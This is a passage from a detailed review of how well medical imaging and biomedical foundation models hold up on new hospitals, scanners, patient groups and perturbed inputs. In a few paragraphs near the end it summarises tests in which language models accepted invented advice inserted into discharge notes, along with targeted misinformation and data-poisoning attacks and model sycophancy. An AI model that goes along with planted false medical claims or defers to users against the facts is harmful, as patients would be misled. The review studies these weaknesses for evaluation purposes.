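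The evidence is most direct for the training method, because researchers can compare the same encoder before and after a change in training. The 2026 fine-tuning paper introduces SPECTRA, which uses images of the same tissue block under 13 stains and seven scanners. Training pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under two combinations of stain and scanner, and pushes away the embeddings of other spots imaged under the second combination. All the candidate matches share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder has to use the tissue to find the right one.

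SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders it was applied to. The smallest gain was for Virchow2, already the most robust, which rose from 0.861 to 0.909, and the largest was for Phikon-v2, which rose from 0.470 to 0.836. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each encoder to keep. But average AUC also rose for every encoder on 38 separate slide-classification tasks that played no part in that choice. Calibration worsened for several encoders.

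Other groups have reported similar results. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small add-on with heavily altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied another procedure to ten encoders, but according to the SPECTRA paper, the preprint did not describe the training method as of September 2026, so nobody else could reproduce it.

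A model with a better index doesn't always diagnose better at a new hospital. The index matched BEETLE results at the extremes, with Virchow2 doing best and Phikon-v2 doing badly on both. But when Gustafsson and Rantalainen tested transfer from Radboud to Karolinska, H0-mini, an encoder designed for robustness, showed no clear advantage over the larger model it was distilled from.

### The limits of frozen encoders

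Nearly all these studies used frozen encoders, which makes encoders easy to compare, but a low score can come from either the encoder or the classifier. At Karolinska, a modest amount of local training data recovered most of the lost performance. In the blood-cell study, the rankings on familiar and new data agreed better when the classifier copied the label of the nearest example (median rank correlation 0.65) than when it was a linear probe (0.45). Fine-tuning the whole encoder might help further, or it might make the model rely more on a shortcut.

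Many of the "new" datasets may also overlap with the encoders' pretraining data. BEETLE includes slides from a public cancer archive that several developers use for pretraining, and some mammography encoders had processed images from the test datasets. Such overlap would usually make an encoder look more robust than it is, so it cannot easily explain the large drops in performance, but it could affect the rankings.

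### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to pretrain the encoders themselves. They could use one network design and vary three things independently: the number of slides (say 20,000 or 100,000), the number of hospitals that supplied them (2 or 50), and whether training included matched scans of the same tissue. This gives eight combinations, and three runs of each would show how much results vary by chance. The mix of organs and diseases would have to be the same in every combination, because encoders trained on slides from 50 hospitals might otherwise do better only because they had learned from more kinds of disease.

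The test slides should come from hospitals that contributed to none of the pretraining sets, and the laboratory should scan some of them on several machines to separate scanner effects from patient effects. The researchers would adapt each encoder with a frozen probe and with fine-tuning, using labels from one hospital and then from several. They would report accuracy, calibration and the worst hospital's score on a task as difficult as BEETLE's, because an easy task like SemiCOL's would make every encoder look robust.

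If hospital diversity improves robustness, the encoders trained on slides from 50 hospitals should lose less performance at a new site than those trained on the same number of slides from two. If the number of slides matters more, the larger sets should help even when they come from two hospitals. If matched scans remove most of the performance loss in every combination, developers could improve robustness by rescanning a modest number of slides, which would be much easier than persuading dozens of hospitals to share their archives. The 24 pretraining runs would be affordable only with a fairly small encoder, so someone would still have to check the main result on a large one.

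## Does a good average hide failures in groups of patients?

Developers usually choose between models by comparing average scores. This is safe if models that do better on data from the hospitals used in development also do better elsewhere (the accuracy-on-the-line pattern). But the relation may reverse for some patients at a new hospital, in which case the model with the best average could work worse for them than one with a lower average.

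Researchers already knew of exceptions to the pattern. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported cases in which models that performed better on data like their training data performed worse on data from a different distribution. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation can bend the line relating accuracy on the two kinds of data into a moon shape. It also found that agreement between pairs of models, which is used to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data, follows the same line as accuracy when there is no spurious correlation. When there is one, agreement lies above accuracy, so the estimate would be too optimistic.

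### How OODSelect works

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averages conceal many such reversals. Their method, OODSelect, searches a new site's data for cases on which the better models at home do worse:

1. Train many models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar cases.
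2. Run every model on every case from the new site. Record the results in a matrix Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right about case j and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For any subset of S cases, compute each model's accuracy by averaging its entries for those cases.
4. Apply the probit transform to both sets of accuracies and calculate the correlation between them across models.
5. Search for the subset of S cases with the lowest correlation.

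There are far too many subsets to try them all. The researchers therefore give each case a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights step by step to minimise

corr(acc_home, acc_selected) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The search may not find the lowest possible correlation, but it can find a low one.

A small example shows what it looks for. Suppose three models classify six new cases, A to F.

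| Accuracy at home | A | B | C | D | E | F | All six cases | E and F only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

Over all six cases, the models keep their order. With S = 2, the search would select E and F, where the order reverses.

With so few models, chance alone could produce cases like E and F. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and randomly divided them into three groups. They used 60% to find the subset and 20% to choose the search settings, then reported the correlation for the remaining 20%.

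### Chest X-rays and lymph-node slides

The strongest medical result comes from 1,800 models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The researchers trained them on four datasets (CheXpert, the NIH images, PadChest and VinDr-CXR) and tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. Over all 71,433 test images from MIMIC-CXR, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the four original datasets. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60.

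In the paper's detailed results, the reversal is weaker for a subset of the same size (−0.46, standard error 0.14). The results also include two held-out hospitals from the Camelyon data, where 944 models were tested on detecting cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue.

| Correlation with accuracy at home | MIMIC-CXR | Camelyon, hospital 4 | Camelyon, hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
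| Selected images | −0.46 | −0.54 | −0.62 |
| Random images | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Most misclassified images | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Selected images, by rank | −0.32 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Number selected | 55,000 of 71,433 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 60,000 of 146,722 |

*The random and most misclassified subsets are the same size as the selected one.*

Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. At hospital 5 it stayed positive on the selected images, which makes the reversal there doubtful. Even across all of that hospital's images, it was only 0.48, which fits the wide scatter that Miller and colleagues found among models with similar scores at familiar hospitals.

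### What the controls exclude

The random subsets show that testing on fewer images does not by itself cause the reversal. Difficulty can produce some reversal, but much less than OODSelect found. The correlation was zero for the 1,000 X-rays misclassified most often and −0.44 for the 7,500 misclassified most often, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose.

The reversal also appeared in the held-out models, so it is not specific to the models used in the search. It persisted, though less strongly, when the search and the final test used different types of network. The search does not always succeed. On PACS, a set of images of everyday objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset that met the researchers' threshold for a reversal (a correlation of −0.3) had only 250 of 3,929 images.

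But the held-out models had trained on the same data as the others, and the researchers tested them on the same selected images, so the result does not show that the next 1,000 patients at the Boston hospital would include a similar group. To find out, evaluators would have to describe the selected patients, use that description to find similar ones among new patients, and check whether the reversal recurs.

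Wrong test labels could also create a reversal that persists across held-out models. Suppose an X-ray shows a small abnormality but is labeled as having none. Better models are more likely to detect the abnormality, and the test counts them as wrong. MIMIC-CXR probably contains some of these errors, because its labels usually come from software. They could not account for all 55,000 images, but a few thousand could noticeably lower the correlation once the search had left out the images on which better models gained most.

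Errors in the training labels are another possible cause of the reversal. In an experiment with handwritten digits, where colour was a spurious clue to the label, Sanyal and colleagues found a negative correlation only when many labels were wrong. Stopping training before the models fitted the wrong labels could prevent it. A reversal in chest X-rays may therefore reflect both a shortcut and noisy labels.

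As a further control, researchers could run the same search on held-out images from the four familiar datasets. If it found equally large reversed subsets there, the move to Boston could not be the main cause.

### Whether a clinician could name the patients

A hospital can act on a weakness only if it can tell which patients are affected, as it could for the pneumothorax patients who had no chest drain. OODSelect chooses images using the correct labels and the models' mistakes, and a hospital has neither when a new patient arrives.

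Salaudeen and colleagues found afterwards that the selected X-rays differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed support devices such as tubes. The share of X-rays without any finding was almost the same (39%, compared with 38% overall), so a difference in that share does not explain the reversal.

The rate of "Pleural Other", a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, rose from 61% to 68%. These percentages probably cover only some of the images. If 38% of all X-rays showed no finding, a rate of 61% among all X-rays would mean that nearly every abnormal X-ray had this label.

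The researchers also write that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest). A change in the makeup of a subset is only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would calculate the correlation on all patients with a pleural condition, including those the search left out.

For the Camelyon slides, the researchers had too little information about the patients to explain the selection. For the non-medical datasets, they had AI models describe the selected pictures, but the results were inconsistent. OODSelect is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a benchmark than for identifying which patients a hospital needs to protect.

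### A reversed correlation and a failing model

A negative correlation between accuracy at the original hospital and accuracy on the selected patients means that models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. It does not show that any model has low accuracy on those patients. For example, model B could be more accurate than model A at the original hospital and less accurate on the selected patients at a new hospital, while both models are still highly accurate on those patients.

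| | Selected 77% of images | Other 23% | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 70.8% |
| Model B | 79% | 60% | 74.6% |

B is only one percentage point worse on more than three quarters of the images and 20 points better on the rest, so most hospitals would reasonably choose it. If B's accuracy on the selected images were 60% instead, the reversal would be a serious problem. The correlation could be the same in both situations, so evaluators need to report the accuracies as well.

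The example also shows why such a large reversed subset is less surprising than it sounds. Selecting 55,000 of the 71,433 images only required leaving out the 16,433 that contributed most to the positive correlation. The correlation was about zero with 60,000 images and positive (0.46) with 65,000.

The university's publicity made a stronger claim than the paper. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The article also says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

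These percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, from 6% in PACS to about 75% for chest X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the models' transformed scores, so the best model need not have become the worst. The 75% also refers to images chosen by a search, and one patient can have several images. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Salaudeen and colleagues write more cautiously that the usual positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of cases.

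### Adding a second hospital's data

Earlier evidence came from groups that the researchers had defined in advance. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained image networks on one of four chest X-ray datasets, then added a second and trained again. They tested both versions on held-out images from the two hospitals, grouped by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and reported accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

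Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%, so the extra images had evidently offset some of the harm from combining two sources.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to the hospital shortcut. This shortcut correctly classifies sick patients at the hospital where the disease is more common and healthy patients at the other, and misclassifies the rest. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for the patients it classifies correctly and fell for those it misclassifies. If the larger dataset had only made the model more cautious about predicting disease, accuracy should have risen for healthy patients at both hospitals, but in those 37 settings it fell for healthy patients at the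 hospital where the disease is more common.

Adding data from another hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but seldom with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. For most diseases, the result was worse when the disease was rarer at that hospital than at the original one.

One remedy is to remove some images so that the disease is equally common in the data from both hospitals. In the 47 settings where adding the second dataset had hurt performance, balancing the data this way improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but only 33 of those 45 models also beat the one trained at a single hospital. In the 61 settings where the second dataset had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

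These results show how a larger, more varied training set can worsen predictions for a particular group. They are more useful to a hospital than OODSelect's subsets because anyone can identify the groups once the diagnosis is known. But all the models were DenseNet-121 networks, an older design, and each was trained on one disease at a time. A foundation model pretrained on images from dozens of hospitals might rely less on the difference between two of them.

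### Whether fairness carries over to a new hospital

A developer can try to correct a gap between groups, but the correction may not work on data from elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other chest X-ray datasets combined. For three conditions, they measured the gap between two groups in the share of cases missed. For a fourth task, identifying X-rays with no finding, they measured the gap in how often models wrongly called sick patients healthy.

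On test data from the same source as the training data, ordinary training left large gaps between groups of patients, up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Some correction methods, including GroupDRO and DANN, nearly closed these gaps with little loss of AUC. GroupDRO trains the model to improve on the group where it performs worst. DANN trains the model to produce features from which a second network cannot identify the patient's group.

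Models with higher overall AUCs on the original data still tended to perform better on the new data, but their fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap on the original data and the gap on the new data was negative in five and weakly positive (below 0.5) in three. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age. It was −0.50 for detecting pneumothorax when they were grouped by sex and race together, so models with smaller gaps on the original data tended to have larger ones on the new data.

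Yang and colleagues show how a gap can appear after a move:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1 − change for group 2).

In one example, a model trained on CheXpert misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

A developer with data from only one hospital therefore has to guess which model will be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing, on average over 42 settings. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. The p-value for one version of this comparison is below 10⁻⁹⁰, but it appears to come from 1,000 resamples of the same 42 settings, so it greatly overstates the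 evidence. However, fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups when identifying X-rays with no finding.

### Demographic gaps in chest X-ray foundation models

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that way of choosing. The study compared three classifiers on top of a frozen foundation model, RAD-DINO: a linear probe, a small neural network, and attention pooling, which combines features from several layers of the encoder. It trained them to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR and used test sets that gave each demographic group equal weight and kept disease prevalence constant.

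Attention pooling had the highest AUC for all eight findings. For pneumonia, it scored 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the linear probe. But it did not consistently reduce the gaps between patients of different races or sexes. Only the gaps between X-ray views, such as frontal and side images, shrank fairly regularly as the classifiers became more complex.

The researchers also applied attention pooling to different layers of RAD-DINO. The early layers contained the least information about race, yet produced some of the largest gaps. Choosing the model with the least racial information would therefore have been a poor way to reduce the gaps in this experiment.

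This does not refute Yang and colleagues, who measured errors at a threshold and compared far more models. Gupta and colleagues compared AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold. A model could have the same AUC for Black and white patients but give Black patients lower scores overall, so a common threshold would miss disease in more of them. Gupta and colleagues also used only one dataset, so their study cannot show which gaps would persist at another hospital.

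*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared the performance of several pretrained models across patients' sex and age groups and found some bias in most of them. DINOv2, which was pretrained on everyday images, had no significant gaps but the lowest median score. Similar scores across groups can therefore mean that a model performs poorly for all of them. The developers described their own models as among the least biased, but independent researchers would need to confirm this.

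*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reported gaps in the area under the precision-recall curve on CheXpert of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. This metric depends on how common a disease is, so part of a gap may reflect different disease rates between groups rather than different model quality.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a conventional network performed better for men than women in CheXpert, the NIH images and PadChest. It linked poorer performance in some groups to having less training data from them. But Yang and colleagues report that women make up 50.4% of PadChest, so a shortage of women is unlikely to explain the gap in that dataset.

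### What reporting by group can reveal

Reporting results by group is the most direct way to find out whether a model misses more disease in women than in men, or in older patients than in younger ones. Readers can see who is affected and by how much, and a hospital can compare the groups with its own patients. The evaluator also chooses the groups before seeing the errors, which avoids the main difficulty with OODSelect.

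Yang and colleagues could check racial gaps at only one new source, because only two of their six chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, included race. Rare conditions also leave few cases to compare across groups. VinDr-CXR has 6,354 images and a pneumothorax rate of 0.7%, which leaves about 44 positive images to split by sex or age.

A performance gap between groups may come from a harder task, less accurate labels or a shortcut, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which. A model with no gap may still be unfair. If doctors have missed more disease in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes could appear equally accurate in every group.

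### What would settle the question for foundation models

Most of the models in these studies were conventional classifiers. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on the task, and the reversals disappeared. Accuracy on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy at home. They warn that this doesn't prove robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their pretraining data, so neither set was clearly "home".

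A better test would adapt many foundation models at one group of hospitals, using both frozen encoders and fine-tuning, and test them at hospitals absent from pretraining. Clinicians would list the patient groups beforehand, including clinical ones such as patients with chest drains or pleural disease. For each group g, the researchers would calculate what patients lose when a developer chooses f*, the model with the best average at home:

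loss(g) = (accuracy of the best available model for g) − (accuracy of f* for g).

For models A and B above, the loss on the selected images is one percentage point. This loss measures the harm of choosing a model by its average more directly than a correlation does. To avoid favoring models that did well by chance in small groups, the researchers should choose each group's best model using half of the group's patients and measure the loss on the other half.

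They could also run OODSelect on images from one new hospital, ask radiologists to check the labels and describe the selected patients, and then test that description at a second hospital. If the losses were small for every group at several hospitals, developers could choose a model by its average with more confidence. If a large loss recurred in a group that clinicians could recognise, that would be a good reason to choose a different model or to restrict the use of the model with the best average.

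## Do altered test inputs predict failures in practice?

Confirming that a model performs poorly on a group of patients requires data from several hospitals, which many developers do not have. A perturbation test uses existing patient data. Software blurs an image, changes its colours or edits a clinical note, and the evaluator compares the model's performance before and after. The patient and the correct label stay the same, so any drop in performance comes from the alteration. Other researchers can also repeat the test exactly.

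The main objection to altered test inputs is that they may never occur in a clinic, so a model could fail the test and still work well in use. A model could also pass the test and then fail at another hospital because of a difference the test left out.

A perturbation test might predict how much accuracy a model will lose at a new site, or only which of several models will lose least. Ranking the models is easier and would be enough for a hospital choosing between products.

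### Forty changes to medical images

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 40 kinds of perturbation across eight types of medical imaging. Twelve were general changes such as noise, blur and compression. The other 28 imitated problems of particular equipment, such as metal streaks in CT scans and bubbles in endoscopy.

The researchers set five severity levels using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look (identical images score 1). Similarity to the original image was 0.90 to 0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50 to 0.59 at the most severe. This makes different perturbations about equally visible at a given level, but it doesn't show how often a clinic would see each one.

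Two of the models were segmentation models, which outline structures such as tumours. Cui and colleagues adapted them in several ways and scored how well their outlines overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 1. Perturbing the test inputs lowered the score by an average of 0.025 after full fine-tuning and 0.048 after LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

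Cui and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method largely determines robustness, but most of LoRA's disadvantage came from one of the two models. With SAM-Med2D, LoRA lost 0.051 under the general perturbations and full fine-tuning lost 0.019. With MedSAM, the losses were 0.025 and 0.021. The LoRA versions were also less accurate on unaltered images, so they may have been worse models overall. Phuntsho and colleagues' review found no consistent ranking of adaptation methods.

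The researchers also stress that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations for segmentation were specific to medical imaging. This is weak evidence that such perturbations do more damage, because the segmentation tests used only 19 kinds of perturbation, so the top 15 included most of them.

The other five models were vision-language models, which answered questions about images, wrote captions and located structures.

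| Model and task | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, locating structures (LoRA) | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5, locating structures (LoRA) | 69.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering questions (no fine-tuning) | 67.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, answering questions (no fine-tuning) | 50.0% | about 44% |

Caption scores hardly changed, but the metric counts words shared with a reference caption, so a model could name the wrong side of the body with little effect on its score. The models needed fine-tuning only to locate structures, so the study cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the task.

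Gemini's result needs confirmation because the paper gives about 8 points as the largest drop from any one perturbation in question answering. That is too low to be an average over all five models if Gemini alone lost 36 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are older models, so the results may not apply to their successors.

### Simulated stains and 306 tumour classifiers

A perturbation is more convincing when its strength comes from measurements of real variation. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) did this for haematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes laboratories use on most tissue slides. They measured the dyes' colours and strengths in a public collection of the same tissue prepared with 11 staining methods and scanned on seven machines.

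The simulation relies on a law of optics. If I is the light that passes through a point on the slide and I₀ is the light that enters it, the optical density is −log(I/I₀), and it is proportional to the amount of dye. A point that lets through half the light would therefore let through a quarter if it held twice as much dye. Software can split each pixel's density into the contributions of the two dyes,

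density ≈ h·(colour of haematoxylin) + e·(colour of eosin) + remainder,

and then rebuild the image with different amounts h and e, or with different dye colours. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

The researchers used this method to test 306 classifiers that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, in bowel cancer slides. They had trained 300 of them on features from three frozen encoders, and other groups had published the remaining six. The test set was SurGen, which has slides from 738 patients. Each classifier processed the original slides and four simulated versions.

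| Version of the slides | Classifiers that scored highest on it | Median change in AUC | Largest fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | – | – |
| Paler dyes | 30 | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Darker dyes | 127 | +0.001 | 0.044 |
| More distinct colours | 51 | −0.001 | 0.032 |
| More similar colours | 33 | −0.006 | 0.078 |

The AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The gap between a classifier's best and worst AUC across the five versions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Most of the median changes were tiny, and more classifiers did best with darker dyes than with the original ones. On the original slides, 65 classifiers did best, close to the roughly 61 that would have if all five versions had been equally easy.

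These simulated stains are plausible, but some may be too mild. The two dyes differed more in colour in some SurGen slides than in the most distinct simulated version. The simulation also leaves out section thickness, focus, tissue folds and other features of real slides. Schoenpflug and colleagues warn that calibration could change even if AUC stays stable.

Ten classifiers had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. The researchers suggest using the gap to choose among such models because their AUCs are similar. Those built on the UNI2-h encoder had gaps of 0.009 to 0.013, and those built on H-Optimus-1 had gaps of 0.020 to 0.024. But the 95% confidence intervals for the gaps were typically 0.019 and 0.031 wide, respectively, so the evidence for choosing one encoder over the other is limited.

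### False advice in clinical notes

Evaluators can alter text as well. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of 20 language models in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to a summary of the study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two doctors inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The team also used a set of simulated cases and 140 false claims from online forums. Most accounts report more than 3.4 million prompts in total, although Becker's Hospital Review reported nine models and over 1 million prompts.

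The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. Models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of these prompts. For those based on discharge notes, HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports a rate of 47%. One invented recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus.

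The researchers then presented each claim with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt appealed to the claim's popularity, but rose when it appealed to authority. A test that uses only one wording could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how often a model would accept false advice from real users.

University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted, on average, more than 45% of the false claims they were given, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models fine-tuned for medicine did worse than general ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to the models that hospitals use now.

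HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, as saying that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and forum posts doesn't establish this, because the two sources contained different claims. A model may have learned from its training data that a popular internet myth is false, but that data is unlikely to include a recommendation that a doctor invented for the study. Putting the same claim in both formats would separate the effect of style from that of content.

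HealthExec also reports that every prompt contained misinformation. If so, a model that called every recommendation false would have had an acceptance rate of zero, the best possible score. The test would also need unaltered notes, just as the drug-interaction test described earlier needs safe requests that the chatbot should approve.

The study does not show how often models would repeat false advice in a hospital, which depends on how often real notes contain such errors and on the task the model is given. A model that summarises notes is not told to look for mistakes, so it might miss more of them than the models in the study did. Tests that reword a question check whether the answer stays the same, but a model can be consistently wrong, as Gemma 2 was on many exam questions.

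### Altered proteins and microscope images

Molecular data also contain errors. *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* (Duan and Zhang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presented 2,128 experiments on 11 models and seven datasets. Some imitated laboratory errors, such as atoms recorded slightly out of place or missing parts of a protein. Others changed how the software prepared the data, for example by varying how close two parts of a protein had to be for the model to treat them as neighbours.

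Different models failed on different changes. ESM3 and ProNet both failed when the atoms' positions became noisy enough. Mislabelling the amino acids in the data file made ESM3 fail but had little effect on ProNet, which relies more on the protein's shape. A laboratory therefore needs to know which errors are common in its own data before it can use such results to choose a model.

GearNet, which predicts a protein's function from its structure, lost 6–15% of its accuracy at identifying enzymes when the atoms in the structures were moved. The accuracy of BLAST, an older program that searches for proteins with similar sequences, barely changed. BLAST uses only the order of the amino acids, so moving the atoms does not change its input. Duan and Zhang conclude that foundation models are more brittle than traditional tools, but the comparison shows the advantage of using sequences when structures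 are noisy. BLAST might do worse if the errors were in the sequence.

The largest drop came from changes in data preparation. GearNet's score on one function-prediction task fell from about 0.7 to 0.1 when its map of neighbouring parts differed from the original by 1%. A laboratory that kept the developer's settings would avoid this drop.

The exception was cryo-electron microscopy, in which software combines many noisy images of a molecule into a 3D structure. The table gives the resolution that the program CryoDRGN achieved, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), where lower is better.

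| Change to the images | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3.50 | 3.50 | 8.61 |
| Rotation | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.57 |
| Sideways shift | 3.50 | 7.20 | 64.66 |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The abstract of *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* describes the cryo-EM models as surprisingly robust even in the worst case. This is true for adversarial pixel changes, but a severe sideways shift destroyed nearly all the detail. The adversarial search evidently did not allow such a shift.

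Duan and Zhang suggest that CryoDRGN is robust because it combines many views of the same molecule, so random noise averages out. A classifier that receives one image of a patient doesn't have this advantage. CryoDRGN is also usually trained from scratch on each set of images, so its robustness is weak evidence about models that rely on broad pretraining.

In another experiment, the researchers chained three programs together to design antibodies. The confidence scores from the second program, AlphaFold 3, were consistently high, but the third program's estimates of how strongly the antibodies would bind varied widely. An evaluation that checked only AlphaFold 3's confidence scores would have missed this instability.

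### Deliberate attacks

In security testing, a weakness matters even if ordinary patients would never expose it, because an attacker can choose the most damaging input. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can make medical models give false information. Ordinary users can also mislead a model. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) linked false medical information to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user.

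In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data a model learns from or consults. A perturbation test can easily miss this, because the damage may affect only a few topics. A hospital can reduce the risk by controlling who can change that data and checking where it came from. A successful attack is good evidence of a security problem, but it is little help in predicting how the model will perform with a new scanner.

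### Rankings of pathology encoders

To test whether perturbations predict failures in practice, researchers have to compare the same models under simulated and real shifts. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) come close to this comparison in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, using 12 pathology encoders and two ordinary image networks. They froze each encoder, trained a linear probe on each of four datasets, and ran two tests.

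The first study used 11 kinds of perturbation. For each kind, software searched for the most damaging version within a set limit, and the researchers averaged the AUC as they raised the limit. These averages were about 0.8–1.0 for blur, rotation and cropping, but 0.4–0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. The low scores are partly due to the search, because noise from a real scanner isn't selected to do the most damage.

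For the second test, the researchers grouped the images in each dataset into five clusters by feature similarity, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The average AUC was 0.02 to 0.23 lower than with random splits, depending on the dataset. The largest drop was on a dataset whose random split could put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets, so some of that drop reflects an inflated random-split AUC.

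The older and smaller encoders and the ordinary networks generally did badly on both tests. The two tests agreed less on the better encoders. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 ranked highest under perturbation, while Virchow2, UNI2, H-Optimus-0 and H-Optimus-1 were among the steadiest across clusters. These groups share two encoders, but two random groups of four from the 12 encoders would share 1.3 on average, so the overlap is weak evidence of agreement. Yajnik and colleagues do not report a rank correlation.

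Some of the agreement at the bottom may also reflect general model quality, because the perturbation score averages the AUC itself, not the loss of AUC. A model that is better on unaltered images therefore has an advantage. For example, a model whose AUC falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.55 averages 0.75, the same as one that falls steadily from 0.85 to 0.65, although the first loses twice as much.

The clusters came from within each dataset, so they do not show what happens at a new hospital. Other studies have tested some of the same encoders on images from several hospitals or scanners.

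| Encoder | Yajnik and colleagues: perturbations | Schoenpflug and colleagues: simulated stains | De Jong and colleagues: robustness index | Akebli and Della Mea: non-invasive tiles called invasive on a new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Among the best four | Less robust than UNI2-h | 1.2 | 14.1% |
| UNI2-h | Among the best four | More robust than Virchow2 | 0.93 | – |
| Phikon-v2 | Among the best four | – | 0.74 | 30.4% |

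A high ranking under perturbation does not guarantee good performance across hospitals. The clearest example is Phikon-v2, which ranked among the best encoders under perturbation but did badly on both tests that used slides from several hospitals.

Virchow2 had the best robustness index, but in the stain study it was less robust than UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1. Schoenpflug and colleagues call this unexpected. Both results can be right, because the index measures which images an encoder places close together, while the stain study measures the predictions of a classifier trained on the encoder's features.

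The stain study also provides indirect evidence of predictive value. The researchers trained 300 of the 306 classifiers on a different collection of slides, so these classifiers' AUCs on the original SurGen slides measure performance on new data. Classifiers with smaller gaps between simulated stains tended to have higher AUCs, but the correlation was only −0.28, which means the gap accounted for about 8% of the variation in AUC. The correlation was stronger among classifiers built on UNI2-h (−0.51) and not statistically significant among those built on H-Optimus-1 (−0.14). These figures do not account for each classifier's accuracy on familiar slides, so they do not measure how well the gap predicts a loss of performance.

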